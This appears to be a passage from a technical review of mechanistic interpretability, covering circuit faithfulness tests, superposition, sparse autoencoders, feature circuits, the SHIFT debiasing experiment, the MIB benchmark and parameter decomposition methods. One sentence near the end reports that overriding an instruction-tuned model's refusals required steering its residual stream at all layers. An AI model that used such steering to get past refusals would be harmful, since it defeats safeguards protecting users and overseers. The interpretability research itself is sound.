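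Stricter tests also require a circuit to be necessary, meaning that the model fails without it. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many published circuits failed when Shi and colleagues and others tested them for both sufficiency and necessity in 2024. Redundancy in the network makes such failures likely. If either of two units can produce the output, as in an OR gate, a circuit with one unit is sufficient but not necessary, and only the circuit with both units passes both tests.

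### Different circuits with equal accuracy

Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits by learning a mask for IOI in GPT-2 small, then learning another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. With everything else zero-ablated, each circuit scored the right name above the other name on every prompt. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. They call this overlap close to chance, though two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

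In 20 runs with the penalty, the circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. In 20 runs without the penalty, the circuits had only 20 edges in common. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many valid circuits, all active in the normal model.

The accuracy test is lenient, however, because a circuit only has to rank one name above another. A stricter criterion leaves fewer alternative circuits. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning to choose between the two names, its circuits shared 35 of the 644 edges that appeared in any run. The circuits shared 226 of 787 when the goal was to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

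Some of the alternatives may also depend on the ablation. Starting from the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit that was right on 86.7% of prompts. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. In the full model, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which attends to Mary and lowers her logit. In this circuit, its queries and keys receive no input, so it must attend equally to every position. John appears twice and Mary once, so a head that suppresses the names it attends to would suppress John more. This would explain the right answers, but it is almost the opposite of what the head does in the full model.

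### One mechanism or several

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different circuits can be versions of the same mechanism. In their copying task, a model is given five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. They ran ACDC separately on words from four frequency bands and on a mixed set, three times each, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

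The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. But edges found in only one band's circuit usually helped on the other bands too. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits also differed between repeated runs on the same band. To check the procedure, Bayat Makou and colleagues applied it to small models they had trained to follow two different rules, and it correctly found different mechanisms.

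They also found that a loose test can hide these differences. Accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher if the test keeps all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, rather than only the selected edges.

Other studies report that circuits differ within a task. Wu and colleagues computed a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 small must match a verb to its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. They doubt that any circuit can cover a whole task, because a task can have countless templates. But their evidence is the lack of overlap, and the copying study shows that overlap can be a poor guide to function.

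Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested directly whether a circuit found for one variant of a task works on another. They made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in up to three models. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. Any loss larger than the estimated noise counted as a failure, so some of these failures may be small, but others were large. When Qwen2.5-7B had to recall which object was in a box, the circuit for the first box in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth box.

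This seems to contradict the copying study, but copying may use one mechanism across many inputs, while IOI and recalling objects use several. When Rai and colleagues tested a task similar to copying, continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions, compared with only 3 of 21 on IOI. The two studies also varied different things, since changing word frequency leaves the structure of the prompt intact.

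High faithfulness cannot settle how many mechanisms a circuit contains. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts about objects in boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on objects in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

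The mixed circuit works on both tasks, although each single-task circuit fails on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 70% in only one of them and 2% in neither. It is therefore mostly a combination of the two circuits. Someone who thought the mixed tasks were a single task would have no reason to suspect this from the circuit's faithfulness.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select, which removes arbitrary choices between interchangeable edges. Rai and colleagues instead recommend grouping prompts with similar edge scores, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups only as hypotheses about separate mechanisms and test each circuit on the other groups' prompts.

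## What superposition and polysemantic neurons do to attribution

Attention heads and neurons are convenient units for attribution because the architecture defines them, but a network's features may not correspond to single heads or neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Attributing the same output to features instead would divide it differently.

### Why sparse features can share dimensions

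Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their basic model takes a list of feature values x, compresses it into fewer dimensions, and tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the hidden layer h, and training adjusts W and the bias b to bring x′ close to x. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. A readout along one direction then also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, an effect called interference.

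Sharing dimensions can still reduce error if the features are sparse (each is zero on most inputs). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share one neuron with activation h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are 1. Then h is 0 and both readouts are wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always guessing 0 for the second gives an error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below ½, and at p = 0.05 it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. The ReLU is essential, because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

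If two independent features are each on with probability p, the benefit of representing either one is proportional to p, while the chance that both are on together is p². *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) concludes that interference between features that are on together mainly limits superposition, and that this interference stops mattering once features are rare and uncorrelated enough. Features that never occur together, such as different word sequences at the same position, are ideal for sharing neurons.

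Interference between two features depends on their activations as well as the angle between their directions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) measures it by multiplying the overlap of the directions by how often both features are active and by the average product of their values when they are. Overlap can also be useful, because a model can arrange correlated features so that each strengthens the other's readout, according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026).

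### Storing features and computing with them

Computing new features takes more resources than storing existing ones. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Hänni and colleagues for computing the AND of every pair of yes-or-no features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives that pair's AND, with a small error if few features are on. Since each AND is spread over many neurons, ablating one neuron only slightly changes each of the many ANDs it contributes to.

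If only a fixed number of features can be on at once, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its dimension m. Adler and Shavit showed in 2024, by counting bits, that the number a network can compute has a much lower limit. A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds about m² bits. Specifying an ordered list of d ANDs takes about d log d bits, so if the network must be able to compute any such list by setting its weights, d can be at most about m²/log m. One particular list may need far fewer neurons.

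In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute the absolute values of sparse features, and found that some neurons mainly cancel errors introduced by others. For example, a neuron might have input weights of 2 and −½ for two features and output weights of ½ and 2. If only the first feature is on, with a value of 1, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds 1 to the first output, which is correct, and 4 to the second, which should be 0. Another neuron inhibits the second output strongly enough to make the sum negative, and the final ReLU turns it into 0.

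An attribution for that second output would be confusing. Ablating the inhibiting neuron raises the output from 0 to 4, while ablating the first neuron changes nothing. If the inhibition is at least 4, the Shapley values are 2 for the first neuron and −2 for the inhibiting one, so both get large scores even though the output is correctly zero.

It is less clear when training leads networks to compute in superposition. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The first network seemed to do better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, but this advantage disappeared when other researchers removed an unintended linear term from the task. A later network shared its neurons among features, with 5 to 7 neurons per feature and 10 to 12 features per neuron, but only when training penalised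 large errors more heavily than squared error does.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features even if their directions don't overlap. Suppose two features lie along the axes of two neurons. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlapping directions from which a decoder can still recover the features, not by how neurons respond.

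Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons, even in networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. In 2024 Lecomte and colleagues showed that random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and that noise or a penalty favouring sparse activations can keep them there.

Other neurons only appear polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that words with several meanings can distort measures of superposition. A neuron that responds to both meanings of "match" may detect only the word itself.

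These alternatives are easy to overlook. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) studied the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They found a unit that responded to circles, squares and the colour pink, and took this as proof of superposition. But they recorded the outputs of the MLP blocks, which go straight into the residual stream, and nothing in the architecture encourages features to line up with the individual entries of that vector. The result could be explained just as well by features that are rotated relative to those entries. They also report that features that shared more units were harder to tell apart in the encoder's final output, but describe the correlation as weak.

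### Three features in two neurons

Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The neurons' activations are the sum of the directions of the active features. A feature's readout is the dot product of the activations with its direction, passed through a ReLU. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. If only one feature is on, its readout is 1 and the ReLU turns the other two from −½ into 0. If all three are on, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder could distinguish this from an input with no features.

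With features 1 and 2 on, the neurons' activations are (½, √3/2). Readouts 1 and 2 are both ½, because each feature halves the other's readout. Zeroing neuron 1 lowers readout 1 to 0 but raises readout 2 to ¾.

To attribute readout 2, we can choose either the two neurons or the two active features as the units:

| Units | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1 and 2) | Shapley value of unit 1 | Shapley value of unit 2 |
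|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0 | 0 | ¾ | ½ | −⅛ | ⅝ |
| Features | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | −¼ | ¾ |

For example, neuron 1 gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(½ − ¾) = −⅛. Each pair of scores adds up to ½ and satisfies all four Shapley axioms. The axioms determine how to divide the output only after we have chosen the units, so we can't use them to choose between neurons and features.

The neurons' scores also depend on how the features are oriented. If we rotate the three directions together until w₂ lies along neuron 1's axis, every readout stays the same on every input. But neuron 1 now gets the whole ½ for readout 2, and neuron 2 gets nothing. The features' scores are still −¼ and ¾. We can rotate the directions like this without changing the readouts in the residual stream, but not among MLP neurons, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

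Scoring the features shows directly that feature 1 interferes with readout 2, but it requires knowing the features' directions. In a real network, researchers have to estimate these, for example with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The number of units can also vary greatly with the kind of unit scored. In Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counts 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, 239,616 MLP neurons, and between 10,700 and 31,100 SAE features that receive a non-zero score on a given example.

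### What a neuron's score hides

The activation of neuron 1 is x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃, where xᵢ is the value of feature i. When x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, feature 1 contributes 1 and feature 2 contributes −½, so the activation is ½. A single score for the neuron doesn't separate these contributions.

This mixing can also make a neuron's effects cancel when averaged over prompts. If only feature 2 is on, zeroing neuron 1 lowers readout 2 from 1 to ¾, so the neuron's ablation score is +¼. If features 1 and 2 are both on, zeroing it raises readout 2 from ½ to ¾, so the score is −¼. If the prompts contain equal numbers of both cases, the average score is zero.

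Zeroing a neuron to remove one feature also damages others. Zeroing neuron 1 eliminates readout 1 but also lowers the readout of feature 2 or 3 from 1 to ¾ when that feature is on alone. Subtracting x₁w₁ from the activations would remove feature 1 without damaging the others.

Trained models show similar side effects. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares masking a whole neuron with masking it only when its activation is in the range typical of the target concept. The narrower intervention reduced unintended effects on other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by 14 on Llama. But masking by range can't separate concepts with similar ranges. In the three-feature example, neuron 1 activates at 1 when only feature 1 is present and at −½ when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is, so a range would separate feature 1 from the others but not feature 2 from feature 3.

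In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers ablated 3,000 neurons for each of several concepts in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply for concepts such as Pokémon and superheroes. In the larger model, accuracy stayed about the same for people and improved for presidents. The questions about presidents all asked for dates, so the ablated neurons may have contained other knowledge about presidents that interfered with the answers, but the experiment didn't trace what those neurons contributed.

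Some neurons are much more specific. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports ablating neurons in GPT-2 that respond to only one sense of a word. Across 53 words, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.55 on sentences that used the target sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences that used the other sense. For the word "match", ablating neurons that respond to both senses harmed prediction equally for both. The sense-specific neurons had 3 to 5 times as much effect on the output as the same number of other neurons in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion. The absolute effects were small throughout.

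### Interference weights

Superposition also affects the connections between features, even if we have identified every feature correctly. The effective weight from one feature to another's readout is the dot product of the two directions. In the three-feature example, each feature has a weight of 1 to its own readout and −½ to the others. The −½ weights exist only because three directions in two dimensions can't all be orthogonal.

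Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights and propose two definitions in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. The first compares the observed weight with the weight in an ideal model that doesn't need to compress its features. The ideal weight from feature 1 to readout 2 is 0, so the whole −½ is interference. The second is based on whether removing the weight makes the model's loss worse. Here, removing it raises readout 2 from ½ to the correct value of 1 when features 1 and 2 are both on, and makes no difference when either is off.

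In two copies of the same toy model trained from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. All these results are preliminary.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They expanded the model into 331 million effective weights between tokens, positions, learned features of the MLP, and logits. In one example, the model correctly added "E" after "IN" to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest direct weight from "IN" raised the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight can only make the model's predictions worse, although other contributions to the logits usually outweigh it.

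Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight changed the model's output. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Selecting weights for removal by size instead worked much worse. Large weights can therefore be nearly irrelevant, and an explanation based only on weights can credit connections that rarely matter.

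They also measured how removing each weight changes the loss, which shows whether the weight helps or harms predictions. Individual weights typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, so estimating their average effects took a billion tokens. The three-feature example showed the same kind of cancellation for neurons. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm from harmful weights was only about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones. Interference is therefore common in this model but does limited damage on ordinary text.

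Attribution for a single prompt avoids part of the problem. It multiplies each weight by the activation of the feature it comes from, so connections from inactive features get no credit. Olah and colleagues say this was their main reason for studying single prompts. Single-prompt attribution still includes interference between features that are active together, such as the −¼ that feature 1 gets for readout 2.

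### How much superposition explains in large models

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is the norm by comparing the number of outputs with the number of dimensions. Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 dimensions to produce logits for more than 128,000 tokens, and the image classifier ResNet-18 uses 512 dimensions for 1,000 classes. The vectors for these outputs must overlap, but this doesn't show that the network represents every token as a separate feature, or that overlap explains polysemantic neurons in earlier layers.

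Another argument for superposition comes from how models improve with size. In one toy model with strong superposition, the loss is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. In 2025 Liu and colleagues fitted a similar relationship to real language models and found an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This evidence also concerns the output layer, with each token counted as a feature, so Shi and colleagues consider it consistent with superposition but not a demonstration of the mechanism.

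Experiments on small classifiers provide stronger causal evidence, but about adversarial attacks rather than polysemantic neurons. These attacks make small changes to an input that activate many overlapping directions at once. When researchers gave one network as many dimensions as classes, its class directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits of MLP neurons performed as well as equally sparse circuits of SAE features. If every feature were spread thinly over many neurons, we would expect the neuron circuits to need many more units. This result weakens the case for replacing neurons with learned features, but it doesn't rule out superposition. The three-feature example needs only two neurons, and both are still polysemantic. The SAEs may also have recovered the features poorly.

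Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition rather than rotation or chance. A direct test for superposition would check whether one decoder can recover more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions. Researchers can run this test on toy models because they chose the features, but in a large language model they first have to find the features.

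## Sparse features and weight components as units

Researchers have to find the directions that represent features before they can attribute an output to those features. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation vector, such as the residual stream at one token position. The SAE's encoder computes one number for each feature in the dictionary:

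f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

After training, most of these numbers are zero on any given input, so f is a sparse code. The decoder multiplies each number by its feature's direction and adds the results:

x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large codes, which pushes most entries to zero. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has entries, so it has room for features in superposition. Training uses no labels. People work out what a feature represents afterwards, mainly by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

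The reconstruction error, ε = x − x̂, is the part of x that the SAE does not reproduce. Even a dictionary with the right directions leaves some error. If x is a single feature direction of length 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE reconstructs only 90% of the vector.

Overlapping directions add to the error even when the dictionary is exactly right. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activations with each true direction and has no bias. If features 1 and 2 are both on, the encoder gives each a value of ½, so the reconstruction is half the length it should be and the other half of the vector goes into the error.

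### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) attributed a model's output to SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input vector had entries, and the reconstruction errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

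They treat x = x̂ + ε as part of the model's own computation. Each feature at each token position becomes a node in the graph, and so does each error. Running the model this way doesn't change its output, because the error restores whatever the SAE missed. Attribution patching then gives the scores

feature i: (fᵢ − fᵢ′)(∇M · vᵢ)

error: (ε − ε′) · ∇M,

where M is the output score and f′ and ε′ come from the corrupted prompt. The scores of all the features and the error add up to (x − x′) · ∇M, the attribution-patching score of the whole vector. Without the error node, some of this credit would disappear.

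Marks and colleagues found that these estimates were accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where they were too small. They therefore used integrated gradients with ten steps, which was practical because the model was so small. They kept every node whose score exceeded a threshold and chose the edges in a similar way.

The method was tested on subject-verb agreement, using four sentence structures. In one, the model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have". Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance, while hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect.

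This comparison favours the features in two ways. First, an error node counts as one node even though it is an entire vector. The circuits' performance fell sharply when Marks and colleagues excluded the residual-stream errors, but less when they excluded the attention and MLP errors. Second, the "neurons" were entries of the same output vectors that the SAEs decomposed, rather than the MLP neurons between the block's two matrices.

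Circuits small enough for people to read are less complete. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, then labelled them. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs directly. Others detect the end of the relative clause and carry the subject's number to that position. This circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

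They also grouped passages automatically by how the model predicts the next token and computed thousands of circuits for the groups. In one group, the model always predicted "to", but the circuit contained two separate mechanisms. One uses a feature that responds to verbs that can take "to" plus another verb, and the other uses a feature that responds to the objects of verbs and prepositions.

### Removing unintended features from a classifier

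A feature circuit can be useful even when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

SHIFT computes a feature circuit for the classifier, and a person then judges which features are relevant to the task. Of the circuit's 67 features, 55 were judged irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. These features were set to zero, and the classifier was tested on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

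| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
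| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Agreement of 50% with gender is chance level, so the classifier's answers carry no information about gender. After the edit and retraining, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the method never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. This is stronger evidence for the features' labels than a faithfulness score, because Marks and colleagues used the labels to choose which features to remove, and the classifier then changed as the labels implied. They couldn't do the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

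The experiment is a limited guide to harder cases because gender is easy to recognise in a list of example passages, and the judges knew what the classifier was supposed to do. Someone searching for an unfamiliar flaw in a large model would not have these advantages to the same degree.

### When the dictionary changes the attribution

Different SAE training runs can produce different features. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) discusses two forms of this inconsistency, feature splitting and feature absorption.

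In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Suppose a feature for animals adds 1 to the output score on every prompt about an animal. If ten narrower features replace it, and each adds 1 on a tenth of those prompts, each adds 0.1 on average. A circuit that keeps only features with an average above 0.2 would include the broad feature but none of the narrow ones, although the model hasn't changed.

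In absorption, a general feature is inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature represents them instead. Suppose the model represents "animal" and "snake" by perpendicular directions a and b of length 1, and its activation on a snake is a + b. A dictionary with the directions a and b represents a snake with two codes of 1, which total 2. A dictionary with a and the combined direction (a + b)/√2 represents it with a single code of about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is smaller. The "animal" feature in this second dictionary is then active on every animal except snakes.

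If the output depends only on a, an attribution on a prompt about snakes should give all the credit to "animal". With the second dictionary, all the credit goes to "snake" instead. Someone reading the passages that activate "animal" would probably miss this gap, since the passages would all be about animals.

Attribution can show that the reconstruction error matters on a prompt, but not what information the error contains. Its share of the variance is a poor measure of its importance, because an output can depend heavily on directions in which activations vary little. When OpenAI researchers replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, GPT-4's text prediction fell to the level it had reached after about 10% of its training compute.

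Some researchers conclude that SAE features are useful descriptions of a model but not the only correct way to divide it into parts. Useful descriptions are enough for an experiment like SHIFT, where an independent test checks the result. But an attribution to SAE features depends on the dictionary as well as the model, so it is worth checking whether different dictionaries agree before trusting any one list of features.

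### MIB's test on known variables

The benchmark MIB has a second part, separate from its circuit tests, which asks whether researchers can find where a model represents a given variable. Mueller and colleagues specify a simple algorithm for each task and look for a part of the model that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables. For two-digit addition, the variable might be whether to carry a one:

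1. Take two problems, 17 + 25 and 30 + 47. The first requires a carry and the second doesn't.
2. Compute 17 + 25 by the algorithm, but with the carry from 30 + 47. The result is 32 instead of 42.
3. Run the model on both problems, rewrite a hidden vector from each run as a list of features, and copy the features chosen for the carry from the second run into the first.
4. Check whether the model now answers 32.

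The score is the share of such tests on which the model and the algorithm agree. Mueller and colleagues learned a mask from training examples to choose the features. They applied the mask to the vector's raw entries, its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and the features of publicly available SAEs. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the algorithm's predictions to learn new directions. This table shows some scores for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

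| Units copied | Position of the correct answer (ARC Easy) | Carry in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 74% | 54% | 75% |
| Selected vector entries | 69% | 47% | 68% |
| Selected principal components | 72% | 37% | 62% |
| Selected SAE features | 55% | 38% | 64% |
| The whole vector | 47% | 35% | 53% |

The benchmark compares SAE features with ordinary vector entries on 16 combinations of model and variable across Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. The SAE features had the lower average score in all 16, by about seven percentage points. The results for the carry variable are the least informative, because Gemma scored at chance and it might be that neither model uses a carry.

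Mueller and colleagues call the vector entries neurons, but most of these tests used the residual stream, which has no neurons in the usual sense. The results therefore don't show that MLP neurons are good units. Since DAS usually did better than the vector entries, directions that combine several entries seem to matter, and the SAEs mostly failed to isolate them.

The main reply is that SAEs serve a different purpose. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends them for discovery, which MIB doesn't test because every variable in the benchmark is known in advance. SHIFT supports this distinction, since it revealed signals that the training labels couldn't separate from the intended ones. DAS is the better choice if we already have a hypothesis and examples to test it on, but we can't use it to find one.

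Even so, MIB's result counts against the stronger claim that SAEs recover the variables a model computes with. If they did, a mask over SAE features should have isolated those variables at least as well as a mask over arbitrary entries. Better SAEs might do better, and Mueller and colleagues didn't tune every method fully, but they note that SAEs also struggled against simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models.

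### Circuits of ordinary MLP neurons

Neurons looked much less efficient than SAE features because the agreement circuits contained 1,500 neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, attributes most of this gap to the choice of neurons and the scoring method. They repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs that had eight times as many features as their input vector had entries.

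Their first change was to use the MLP activations between the block's two matrices instead of the block's output. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because features tend to line up with MLP neurons, each of which goes through the nonlinear function separately, but not with the entries of the block's output.

Their second change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP, the method based on propagation rules, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller at the same performance, even though they could include error nodes.

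Yao and colleagues provide further evidence from Pythia-1b, where they found a subject-verb agreement circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. They found it using sentences with a phrase between the subject and verb, and it also worked on other sentence structures and on Wikipedia text. However, these studies all concern subject-verb agreement, and other behaviours may use many more neurons.

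To test a task with several steps, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On this prompt, 257 neurons passed the threshold. They picked out 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

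In a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, so one neuron can have a large and specific effect. The account of the whole circuit is less certain, because the researchers selected fewer than a tenth of the neurons, based on how readable their descriptions were, and chose a constant for each group.

A small circuit can also be hard to understand. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for agreement, Arora, Wu and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a blog post based on about 20 hours of exploratory work on Gemma-2-2B, reports that many high-scoring neurons looked polysemantic on a single prompt. Some became easier to interpret when the author compared their activations across similar prompts.

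The same post reports that altering 100 selected neurons could change the model's next word, shifting the relevant logits by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. But altering neurons did not overcome refusals in the version of the model trained to follow instructions. Overcoming them required changing the residual stream at all layers and positions of the prompt.

These results suggest that any new dictionary should have to beat MLP neurons scored with the same method. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, though they remain polysemantic.

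### Splitting the weights into components

SAEs decompose activations, the results of a model's computation. Another approach decomposes the weights that perform the computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that uses weights scattered over several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. A direction in the space of all the weights should then represent this fact. Removing that direction should change the output when the model uses the fact and not otherwise.

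Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the network's weights θ as a sum of components of the same size:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

The components start out arbitrary, and training changes them while the original network stays fixed. On each batch of inputs, APD does the following:

1. Run the original network and compute the gradient of each output with respect to the weights. The attribution of a component combines this gradient with the component's own weights, to estimate how much the component matters for that input.
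2. Add up only the k components with the largest attributions and run the network with these weights alone.
3. Adjust the components to bring this output closer to the original one. Two further losses keep the sum of all the components equal to θ, and keep each component simple, by penalising matrices that act on many directions at once.

Attribution therefore has a different role here. Instead of dividing credit among existing units, it helps to decide what the units will be.

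In the example of three features in two neurons, the weight matrix W has the columns w₁, w₂ and w₃. A successful decomposition splits W into three components, each of which keeps a different column and sets the others to zero. If only feature 1 is on, the first component alone gives readouts of 1, 0 and 0, the same as the full network. If features 1 and 2 are on, the first two components together reproduce both readouts of ½, including the interference. The components' directions overlap in activation space, but no two components share a nonzero weight.

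*Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports that APD recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy models. The first was a superposition model like the example. The second had to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. Researchers later found an unintended linear term in the second model's task, so its ground truth is less certain than it seemed.

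The method is hard to scale because each component has as many weights as the whole network, so a thousand components need a thousand times the memory. The attribution step can also leave redundant components out of the top k, just as gradients can miss the units of an OR gate.

### Learning what can be ablated

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced both the full-sized components and the gradients. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents of the form u vᵀ. Given an input x, a subcomponent computes the dot product v · x and outputs u scaled by the result, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. A mechanism that needs several directions or layers has to be assembled from several subcomponents afterwards.

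SPD trains a second network alongside the subcomponents to predict, for each input, a causal importance gᵢ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between gᵢ and 1, and penalises any change in the output. A second penalty pushes the importances towards zero. A subcomponent can therefore get a low importance only if the output stays nearly the same however much that subcomponent is scaled down, even when the others are scaled down at the same time.

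Random partial ablation can detect subcomponents whose effects cancel when they are removed together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that tests only this could mark both as unused. At random strengths a and b, they would add a − b, which is rarely zero, so SPD has to treat both as important.

SPD worked on the same toy models as APD, and researchers later applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) extended it to a complete language model. This version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the ablations that most damage the model's output. The search uses gradient ascent and can weaken each subcomponent only as far as its predicted importance allows.

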